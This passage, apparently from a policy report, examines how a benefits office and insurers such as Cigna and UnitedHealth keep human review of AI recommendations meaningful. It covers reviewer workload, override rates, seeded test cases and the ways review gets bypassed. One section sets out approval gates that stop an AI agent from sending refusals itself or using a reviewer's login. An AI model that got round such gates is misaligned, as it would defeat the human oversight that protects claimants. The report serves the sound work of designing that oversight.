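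The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole task right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strictest designs for the few cases where they are likely to change the result. The benefits office already does something like this, since most grants never reach a reviewer.

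Judging meal photographs is very different from deciding benefit claims, and forcing measures don't work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Evidence from doctors gives little support for either judging first or seeing the AI's opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 American clinicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and those who judged first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

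Those results come from cases on which the model did well. By itself, it scored at least as high as the clinicians who used it, so those who saw its opinion early were mostly seeing good advice. The trial compared total scores and was not designed to measure how often clinicians caught a wrong suggestion. That rate matters more to an office that relies on reviewers as a safeguard.

Judging first took longer, at 688 seconds a case compared with 631, but this difference was not significant either. When the researchers left out clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

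In the trial, clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the model together with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that it had shifted towards them anyway. If so, its agreement with a clinician was not a fully independent second opinion. To prevent this, the software in the pseudocode saves its output before the reviewer opens the file, and nothing she enters can change it.

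Reviewers can sometimes guess a hidden output. A reviewer who knows that the office's daily queue contains 200 recommended refusals and 40 doubtful grants can assume that any file has an 83% chance of being a recommended refusal. Adding the 20 randomly sampled grants lowers that only to 77%. The screen should also hide the trigger "score below 77" until she has decided, but it should show her which income figures conflict, because this information directs her to evidence.

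### Withholding the recommendation altogether

An office can go further and never show the reviewer a recommendation, as Canada's immigration department does when an officer considers refusing a visa. But the reviewer then loses the benefit of the software's correct recommendations. In the meal experiment, people without AI chose the correct ingredient in 42% of all questions, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice immediately. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion.

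Showing the output only when the reviewer asks for it is a compromise. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others, and none performed significantly better than the rest. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer showing the output on request to requiring an initial judgement, which also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the score.

The choice should depend on the decision. A score adds little when a claimant asks the office to excuse a late form because his mother was dying, so the office can leave the score out. When a claim depends on adding up several irregular incomes, a reviewer who has done her own calculation may find an error by comparing it with the software's.

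### Showing uncertainty

Displaying the software's confidence, which is meant to make reviewers look harder at doubtful cases, did not significantly change performance in a study by Buçinca and colleagues. One design showed the simulated AI's confidence as a percentage next to its explanation when the AI was unsure, and the comparison design showed only the explanation.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

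The experiment measured how much the officers' decisions depended on a score that could easily have been different. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The officers saw no measure of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying one would help.

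The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still have raised their chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or understood that small differences meant little.

The score was also only a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. It contained no recommendation, and the university used no cut-off. Staff who see "refuse" printed in red would probably be influenced more, although the experiment did not compare the two kinds of display.

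The benefits office could use two models in a similar way. If one gave a claim 63 and recommended a grant, and the other gave it 46 and recommended a refusal, the software could send the file to a reviewer as an edge case. If it showed her both numbers after her first judgement, she would see that the result depended on the choice of model. The office would have to maintain a second model, and the queue would get longer. Two models trained on the same outdated tax records could also give the same wrong answer.

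### Explanations that reviewers can check

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer follow the software's reasoning and find mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

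Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given a single diagnosis. The table shows how often each group followed the model. The two figures in a range are for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
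|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors judge when to trust the model. That fits the comparison with the ranked list. It fits the comparison with a single diagnosis much less well, because doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Their advantage over that group came partly from following correct advice more often. The model was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

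The doctors do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time. When the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The model alone also beat every group of radiologists. Reading a short case description is easier than working through a patient's full record.

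Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five named options can look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. A benefits screen that listed five possible grounds for refusal might similarly distract the reviewer from looking for reasons to approve the claim.

Explanations help most when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A benefits reviewer can't verify "Income contributed 42% to this score", but she could check "Monthly wage of €900 from Employer B, tax record dated 3 March" in a minute if the system linked to the record and to any later letter from the employer. This requires the office to keep the source and date of every figure, which older databases often lack.

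### What it costs to disagree

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

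The Home Office told the ICO that staff decide whether to accept or reject each recommendation. It said it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The dispute continued, and on 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

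The Home Office's assurances and the documents can both be accurate, because officials may be fully free to disagree with the software and still find it quicker to agree. Privacy International gives no acceptance rates, so its account shows that the software makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, but not how many decisions this changed.

If reviewers in the benefits office must give a reason only when they override the software, the extra effort could sway their decisions. Suppose that writing a reason takes two minutes, and that a reviewer handles 24 files a day and overrides two of them. She spends four minutes a day writing reasons, and she could avoid that work by always agreeing with the software, even on a doubtful file at the end of the afternoon.

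If every decision needs a reason, the reviewer spends 48 minutes a day writing, but agreeing with the AI no longer saves time over disagreeing. For ten reviewers, the extra work is just over seven hours a day, about one full-time post. The office could reduce that by letting reviewers select the decisive document from a list and add one sentence. Having to give a reason for agreeing should also prompt reviewers to look for evidence, though none of the experiments above tested this.

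People sometimes disagree with a system's output even when doing so takes more effort. Lee and colleagues note that child welfare screeners in Allegheny County often overrode miscalculated scores even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Extra effort probably matters more when no record plainly contradicts the score and a reviewer could defend either answer.

Designers can bring back the imbalance without meaning to. If a language model drafts the letter when the reviewer agrees with a recommendation to refuse a claim, but she has to write the letter herself when she grants it, agreeing is again easier. The software should draft both letters or neither.

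The example policy also has an imbalance, because a second reviewer must agree before the office refuses a claim that the software recommended granting. A reviewer who misses undeclared savings can therefore decide the claim sooner than one who finds them and has to wait for a colleague. The office accepts this because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant. It could require a second reviewer for every refusal, whatever the software recommended, but this would take much more staff time.

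### Bulk approval and second reviewers

A button that confirms 50 refusals at once would defeat the rule, because a reviewer could click it without opening any of the files. In the pseudocode, `release` accepts only an approval for a single case, so a bulk button could not send it a valid approval.

But item-by-item review can be tedious and ineffective if the organisation doesn't allow enough time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found it frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about using the AI's known weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases. These were design workshops, so they are better evidence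 of how people experience the work than of which method finds the most errors.

The benefits office can use some of this without giving up individual decisions. The software could group the day's files with foreign pensions, so that a reviewer looks up the rule once and then signs each decision separately. It can also allow bulk actions that take nothing away from anyone. If a payroll error doubles the reported wages of 60 applicants, a supervisor should be able to send all 60 files back for rescoring with one click.

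A second reviewer can catch an error the first one missed. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a two-person check only for remote identification, but an office that makes benefit decisions can adopt the same idea.

In the earlier example, reviewers overturned ten of the 20 wrong refusals and nine correct ones, leaving 181 refusals for second reviewers. If the second reviewers are as accurate and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers', they will catch five of the ten remaining errors. At €5,000 per wrong refusal, this prevents €25,000 of harm and costs about €3,600 in reviews and €900 in new wrong grants. If the first reviewers missed the ten errors because nothing in the files revealed them, the second reviewers may catch none.

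The software can make the second review more independent by assigning the reviewer and hiding the AI output and the first decision until she has finished. For some cases, it could require her to phone the employer instead of rereading the same record. With the present staff, second reviews would reduce the average time available per file from 17.5 minutes to about ten, so the office would need more reviewers or would have to limit second reviews to the most serious refusals.

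### When the software acts on its own outputs

An AI agent can act on its own outputs. In the benefits office, it might collect a claimant's records, email her employer, decide that she earns too much and send the refusal. The same approval point belongs before the agent sends the refusal. The agent can prepare the letter, but `release` blocks the letter without a reviewer's signature, and the agent must not have access to a reviewer's login.

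The ICO set out its current expectations for agents on 8 October 2026, when it opened a call for evidence. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The approaches it mentions include human approval for high-risk actions and least-privilege access, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

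The ICO also looks at the whole chain of steps, because a person's input at one point may not count as meaningful involvement. If the agent decides which documents to collect and gives the reviewer only a summary, she may never see the letter of dismissal. The reviewer needs the original file and the ability to request more evidence. The office may also need to require human approval for earlier steps, because an email asking an employer about a worker's benefit claim can affect the worker before anyone has decided the claim.

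## Delay, workload and bypass

The benefits office's reviewers receive 200 recommended refusals and 40 doubtful grants each day. At 15 minutes each, these 240 files take 60 hours, so ten reviewers can finish them if each spends six hours a day on files. The earlier examples allowed seven hours, but reviewers also have meetings, emails and training.

The table shows what happens if half the reviewers leave, and if the number of files then rises by half. Writing a reason takes two minutes in every row.

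| Reviewers | Files a day | Minutes per file | Minutes left after writing a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 240 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 360 | 5 | 3 |

In three minutes, a reviewer can compare the tax record with the limit. She probably can't also read the attachments, find the letter of dismissal and recalculate the woman's income, let alone phone the employer.

The five reviewers could instead keep to 15 minutes per file. They would then finish 120 files a day and leave another 120 open. After ten working days, 1,200 files would be waiting, and a claimant who joined the back of the queue would wait ten working days for a decision.

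Even the full team has no slack, because the work takes all 60 of its available hours. If one reviewer is ill for a week, 120 files are left unreviewed by Friday, and her colleagues can't clear them the following week without spending less time on the new ones.

An office with too few reviewers gets longer queues or shorter reviews. Managers see a queue on their dashboard and hear about it from applicants, but a hasty review is harder to notice because it leaves much the same record as a thorough one. Shortening reviews is therefore easier for the office, though it harms applicants whose cases are wrongly decided as a result.

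### How bypass arises

Bypass is any practice that satisfies or avoids the rule on paper while the AI output still decides the case. The simplest form is approving the output at a glance, as did the hiring managers in the ICO's study who rejected red-rated candidates without reading their answers. In the benefits office, the software hides the score until the reviewer has made her own judgement. But if she only glances at the tax record, she will usually reach the same refusal, because the score came from that record.

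Reviewers can sign off cases in bulk even if the office's software accepts only one approval per case. A reviewer can open 50 files in separate tabs and sign them in a row, or a colleague can write her a script that does it.

Managers can also avoid review by relabelling decisions as low-risk. Clause 1 of the example policy covers suspensions. If the office calls them "payment holds pending information", the software no longer treats them as adverse decisions, but the claimant still goes without money. Staff could also phone applicants with low scores and suggest that they withdraw. A withdrawn application needs no decision, so no reviewer sees it.

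Reviewers who must give reasons may be tempted to copy them from case to case. "Income above the limit according to the tax record" would fit most of the day's refusals, including the woman's. Identical wording doesn't prove bypass, since many refusals rest on the same ground. But a reviewer who pastes the sentence before opening the attachments has relied on the data behind the score instead of judging the case.

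Unapproved tools are harder to notice. A reviewer short of time might paste a file into a public chatbot and ask for a summary and a reason for the decision. If the summary omits the letter of dismissal, she decides without considering it, but the reason she enters is still specific, well written and different in every file. She has also given the claimant's personal data to an outside company.

Targets can encourage any of these habits. Suppose confirming a refusal takes a reviewer five minutes, but overturning one takes 20 because she has to phone the employer and redo the calculation. If her target is 12 files an hour, each override puts her three files behind, which discourages overrides even if no manager ever mentions them.

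When a policy bans one form of bypass without changing the workload, people tend to switch to another. If an office forbids copied reasons but still allows only five minutes per file, staff may have chatbots write the reasons instead.

### Overrides on a budget

Some managers limit overrides more directly by tolerating only a certain number. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who follows a default recommendation but can override it a fixed number of times. She sees how much good an override would do in each case and should use one only if that gain exceeds the value of saving it for later. With two cases and one override left, the value of saving it is the average gain she can expect from using it on the last case.

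Suppose managers at the benefits office discourage reviewers from making more than one override a day. In the first of 20 files, a reviewer finds an error that would cost a claimant €4,000. Each of the other 19 files has a one-in-ten chance of containing an error worth €5,000, so the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Keeping the override for a later file is therefore worth about €4,300 on average, and her best choice within the quota is to let the €4,000 error stand.

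Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, how often the caseworker overrides does not depend on how large the gains are. If every error became ten times as serious, waiting would also become ten times as valuable, so she would override exactly as often. How often she overrides depends instead on the shape of the distribution. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, she saves her overrides for them, and if the gains are fairly similar, she uses her overrides early. In the model, then, a reviewer with limited overrides would not correct more wrong refusals if told how serious they are.

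The paper compares the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring formula, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to reconstruct their usual rule and counted the placements that departed from it. The odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter against that rule were 19% lower for every 4.4 additional transitional places that had come free in the previous week.

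Caseworkers also departed from the usual rule more often on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that households who wait over a weekend may have different needs. These findings are associations from an office without an AI tool, so they are modest evidence about how people override software. But they suggest that the same household could get a different answer depending on conditions at the service that week.

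St. Louis had a real shortage, because a place given to one household was no longer available to another. Granting the woman's claim takes nothing from other claimants, so a quota on overrides in a benefits office creates an unnecessary shortage.

### Cigna's denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

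ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records and found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Issuing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 75,000 hours at the benefits office's 15 minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

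The system made it cheaper to deny claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that having doctors review each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after considering it in 2014, when it estimated in a company presentation that the change would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

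Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed one such denial, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

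Cigna says the reporting contained factual errors and mischaracterised a simple process. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and never prevents care, because it applies only after treatment. The company also says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that physicians can resubmit a failed claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a physician individually reviews unmatched claims, no more than 50 at a time.

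Cigna's defence is partly fair, because paying most claims at once helps patients and doctors, and the benefits office does the same with its unflagged grants. But the remaining 6% can still be many people. If the 300,000 denials made up that 6%, the software checked about five million claims in two months. A limit of 50 claims per batch also does not slow a doctor who can sign a batch in ten seconds. Cigna's reply does not include its own figure for review time, which it would need to answer the charge.

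Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only a competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

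At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds, so his order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the challenges that three of the six plaintiffs made to the software, because Cigna supplied evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims and the patients could not counter it. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little here, because a doctor can unthinkingly approve the result of a simple code match as easily as that of a neural network.

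In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### naviHealth's predicted stays

The second case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, has used it since July 2019 for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people.

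Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. Healthcare Dive reported that the suit drew on a Stat News investigation that found UnitedHealth pressed employees to follow the predicted length of stay and refuse payment for care beyond it.

UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and the like, may approve a stay but may not deny one. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The memorandum states that the medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and does not rely on nH Predict.

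In principle this is a sensible design, similar to the benefits office's rule that only a reviewer can refuse. The software may still have influence earlier. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay, although they make the final choice. So a physician could judge a case independently even though the prediction had affected when the question of ending payment came up. That could be harmless planning, but if coordinators were under pressure to refer every patient who outstayed the prediction, it would be the first step of a bypass.

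A Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as software, so the figure cannot show which of them caused the increase.

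The order, dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help settle the matter. They include records on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and on how naviHealth has evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company does not have to disclose the source code. This may matter less than it seems, because the code would show how the software predicts a discharge date but not what happened to employees who ignored that date.

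Most of the original claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The Cigna case also depends partly on a written promise of human judgement. If an organisation tells its customers that a person will decide, a court may hold it to that statement.

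In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a new defence. No ruling has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

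### Prompts that people click away

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about and has under control, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. But if only two alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who dismisses all of them is right 98 times and comes to believe from experience that dismissing them is safe.

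AI agents create a similar habit when they ask for permission before each action. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the requests and found them harmless or had stopped reading them.

The doctors reject the software's output and the programmers accept it, but both choose the quick response that lets them get on with their work. Review can therefore be superficial because of time pressure as well as automation bias. People under time pressure tend to choose whichever answer finishes the task soonest, which in a benefits office is usually a refusal because it needs no phone call.

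### The harm done by waiting

An obvious response is to make the quick answer harder to give. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia either to usual practice or to an alert that came close to blocking orders for warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin thins the blood, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, can strengthen that effect and cause bleeding.

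The alert made doctors less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the trial ended early because four patients who needed treatment immediately got it late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin.

Four delays in a single trial are too few to estimate how often such an alert would cause harm. The trial can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused, because its main outcome was prescribing, not bleeding. It does show that a safety step can harm the people it is meant to protect, even when it works as intended.

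The benefits office faces the same problem when it holds a new application for review. Suppose 48 of the day's 240 files belong to people who qualify. The software wrongly recommends refusing 20 of them, and the other 28 are among the 40 doubtful grants. If five reviewers keep spending 15 minutes on each file and the queue reaches ten working days, all 48 people wait two weeks for their money.

If the reviewers hurry instead, nobody waits, but they might catch only five of the 20 wrong refusals rather than the ten they would catch with careful review. At €5,000 each, the five extra mistakes do €25,000 of harm, or about €520 for each of the 48 people who would otherwise have waited. Hurrying therefore does less harm overall if a two-week wait harms the average eligible claimant by more than €520. The wait could do far more harm than that to someone about to lose her home, though it may do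 less to someone with savings. With careful review, the queue also grows by 120 files a day, so the harm from waiting increases every week.

### Fitting the work to the time

Strom and colleagues tested a measure that almost blocked an action, but they did not test a remedy for the delay it caused. The case for the remedies below rests mostly on arithmetic.

The cheapest option is to choose fewer and better triggers. Under the earlier formula, with a review costing €20, the office sent a grant to a reviewer if the chance of a wrong output was above 23%. But when the queue is full, each review also delays another case. If the office values that delay at €40, a review costs €60 and the threshold for grants rises to 63%. No grant would then go to a reviewer just for a low score, because even a score of 60 means only a 40% chance of error. The threshold for refusals rises only from 3.4% to 4.2%.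 An overloaded office should therefore stop reviewing doubtful grants before it cuts reviews of refusals.

An organisation should also count the errors that reviewers find through each trigger. If a trigger sends them ten files a day and they find one mistake a month, it is a good candidate for removal. The override rates for drug alerts support this, because people who see irrelevant prompts get used to ignoring prompts. However, those rates do not show that reviewers who see fewer files catch a larger share of the errors.

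Staffing has to match the volume of files, because better triggers can't make up for a team with half the reviewers it needs. At 15 minutes per file and six hours a day, each reviewer can handle 24 files. The office needs ten reviewers for 240 files a day and 15 for 360, plus at least one more to cover illness. Managers should do this calculation before any change that adds files. For example, if raising the score threshold would produce 60 more recommended refusals a day, the office would need two and a half more reviewers.

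Muney is right that this makes administration more expensive. But an organisation that can't afford the reviews has better options than pretending to do them. It can pay small claims without review, as Cigna once did. Where the law allows, it can also say openly that software makes the decision and provide the safeguards the law then requires.

A cap on caseload keeps a staff shortage from forcing reviewers to rush. The example policy allows each reviewer at most 30 files a day, which leaves 12 minutes per file. With five reviewers, the office can decide no more than 150 of its 240 files, and 90 stay open. The delay is bad for those 90 claimants, but managers can see the backlog and have to act on it. The cap doesn't guarantee careful work, since a reviewer can still rush through 30 files in a morning. It can also backfire if managers treat 30 as a target for every reviewer.

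Whether people are paid while they wait matters as much as how long they wait. The hard stop already gives people on a benefit a safe default, because their payments continue, but new applicants are harder to protect. If the office paid every applicant the software recommends refusing, it would pay 180 people a day who don't qualify in order to help 20 who do. It could instead offer a small advance to those who report an urgent need, such as an eviction notice, and deduct it from later payments. If eight people a day asked for €200 each, the office would pay out €1,600 a day and lose only what it couldn't recover.

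Emergency exceptions let an action take effect before anyone has reviewed it. Clause 6 of the example policy allows the office to pay doubtful grants without review for up to five working days. Each day, about 12 of the 40 grants would be wrong, at a cost of €100 each, so the office would lose about €1,200, but reviewers would gain ten hours, enough to review 40 refusals. The policy has no such exception for refusals, because a prompt review afterwards does little for a claimant who has already lost her home.

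A hospital might let a doctor who needs both drugs immediately order them, provided that a pharmacist checks the order within the hour. This exception could have prevented the four delays in Philadelphia, but the trial did not test one. It would also make marking an order "urgent" the fastest way past the alert, and doctors would soon learn to do this for orders that could wait. The hospital would need to set a threshold in advance for reviewing urgent orders. For example, if doctors marked more than one order in 20 as urgent, it would check whether those patients had needed the drugs immediately or whether the alert was stopping too many ordinary prescriptions.

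## Checking that the rule works and who answers for it

An auditor can check in a few minutes whether the benefits office follows its own policy by searching a month's records for refusals sent without a reviewer's signature. If she finds none, the office is compliant. The review may still be ineffective, because her search can't show whether the reviewers caught any errors. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors also signed their denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

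Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who phones an employer, corrects a wrong refusal and forgets to enter her reason has broken the example policy but achieved its purpose. The office still has to check both whether reviewers follow the policy and whether their reviews reduce harm. An applicant's claim to human consideration doesn't depend on the output being wrong, so a low error rate wouldn't justify refusals that nobody had read.

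### What the override rate leaves open

Suppose 10 of the day's 200 recommended refusals are wrong, and reviewers override 10.

| Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 |

The override rate is 5% in every row, the same as the software's error rate. A manager who compared the two figures would see them match even on the day when reviewers missed every error and added ten of their own. In the middle row, the reviewers did not change the total number of wrong decisions, since the software alone would also have made ten.

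Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out a real signal from background noise. Measuring how well someone does this takes two rates, which the override rate mixes together: the share of wrong outputs she overturns and the share of right outputs she overturns. In the middle row these are 50% and 2.6%.

It can still serve as a warning. If reviewers had overridden only three refusals that day, at least seven errors would have got through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is too strict over short periods, because a reviewer who gets 20 recommended refusals a day, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, will receive no wrong ones on about 36% of days. Over 200 files, the chance of receiving no wrong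 ones is below one in 10,000, so a reviewer with no overrides has almost certainly missed something. She may not have looked, or the files may have contained nothing that would have revealed the error.

### Measures from everyday work

The office's software already records when a reviewer opens and decides each file. If nobody can read a typical set of attachments in under four minutes, the office can look for reviews that can't have happened by counting the decisions made faster than that. Some fast decisions may be fine, such as when every record shows an income far above the limit. A longer time doesn't confirm a careful review, because the reviewer may have taken a break with the file open.

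The software also stores the judgement each reviewer made before seeing the output. Suppose in one month reviewers first entered "grant" on 200 files that the software recommended refusing, then changed 120 of them to "refuse". Somebody should read those 120 files. If the output led a reviewer to an income she had overlooked, she was right to change her mind. If she had no new evidence, automation bias is the likelier explanation.

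Comparing reviewers is useful only if they receive similar files. Each of the ten receives about 400 recommended refusals a month. About 20 of these are wrong, though that number will usually vary by chance between 12 and 28. A reviewer who overrides only two refusals in a month has probably missed most of the wrong ones in her files. One who overrides 60 has probably overturned at least 30 correct refusals, unless the software sends her all the files involving foreign pensions.

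The office should also compare override rates across groups of applicants. If reviewers override 6% of recommended refusals overall but only 2% of those for disabled applicants, they may be reading those files less generously, or the software may make fewer mistakes about that group. The office can't tell which without an independent estimate of the software's errors in each group, and collecting enough cases may take months for a small group.

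In a blind second decision, another reviewer judges the same file without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision. High agreement can be weak evidence that they decided well. If two reviewers each granted a random 5% of files and refused the rest without reading anything, they would still agree on 90.5% of files (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Two reviewers who trust the same outdated tax record will also agree, and both will be wrong. The files they disagree on are more informative, particularly if a third person then contacts the employer and establishes the facts. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to re-review and overturn decisions in case one reviewer has gone badly wrong.

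Appeals provide evidence from applicants, but the people who appeal are not a representative sample. Suppose the office refuses 3,800 claims in a month, 190 people appeal and 76 win. The successful appeals are 40% of all appeals but only 2% of refusals. The 40% probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The 2% leaves out everyone who had a good case but did not appeal.

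A random sample avoids this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI companies' own research, proposes checking randomly selected outputs for defects and recording whether a person had reviewed each output, how serious the defects were and how long they took to find. The benefits office could similarly reinvestigate 100 randomly chosen refusals a month. The delay matters because an applicant has only a short wait if the office finds a wrong refusal after three days, but may have lost her home if it takes eight months.

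### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong output, which the office places in a reviewer's queue to see whether she catches it. The method has precedents outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite both examples and propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents at AI companies. They found no published test of those reviewers.

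In the benefits office, the test could work as follows:

1. A senior officer takes a closed case whose correct result is certain and changes the identifying details.
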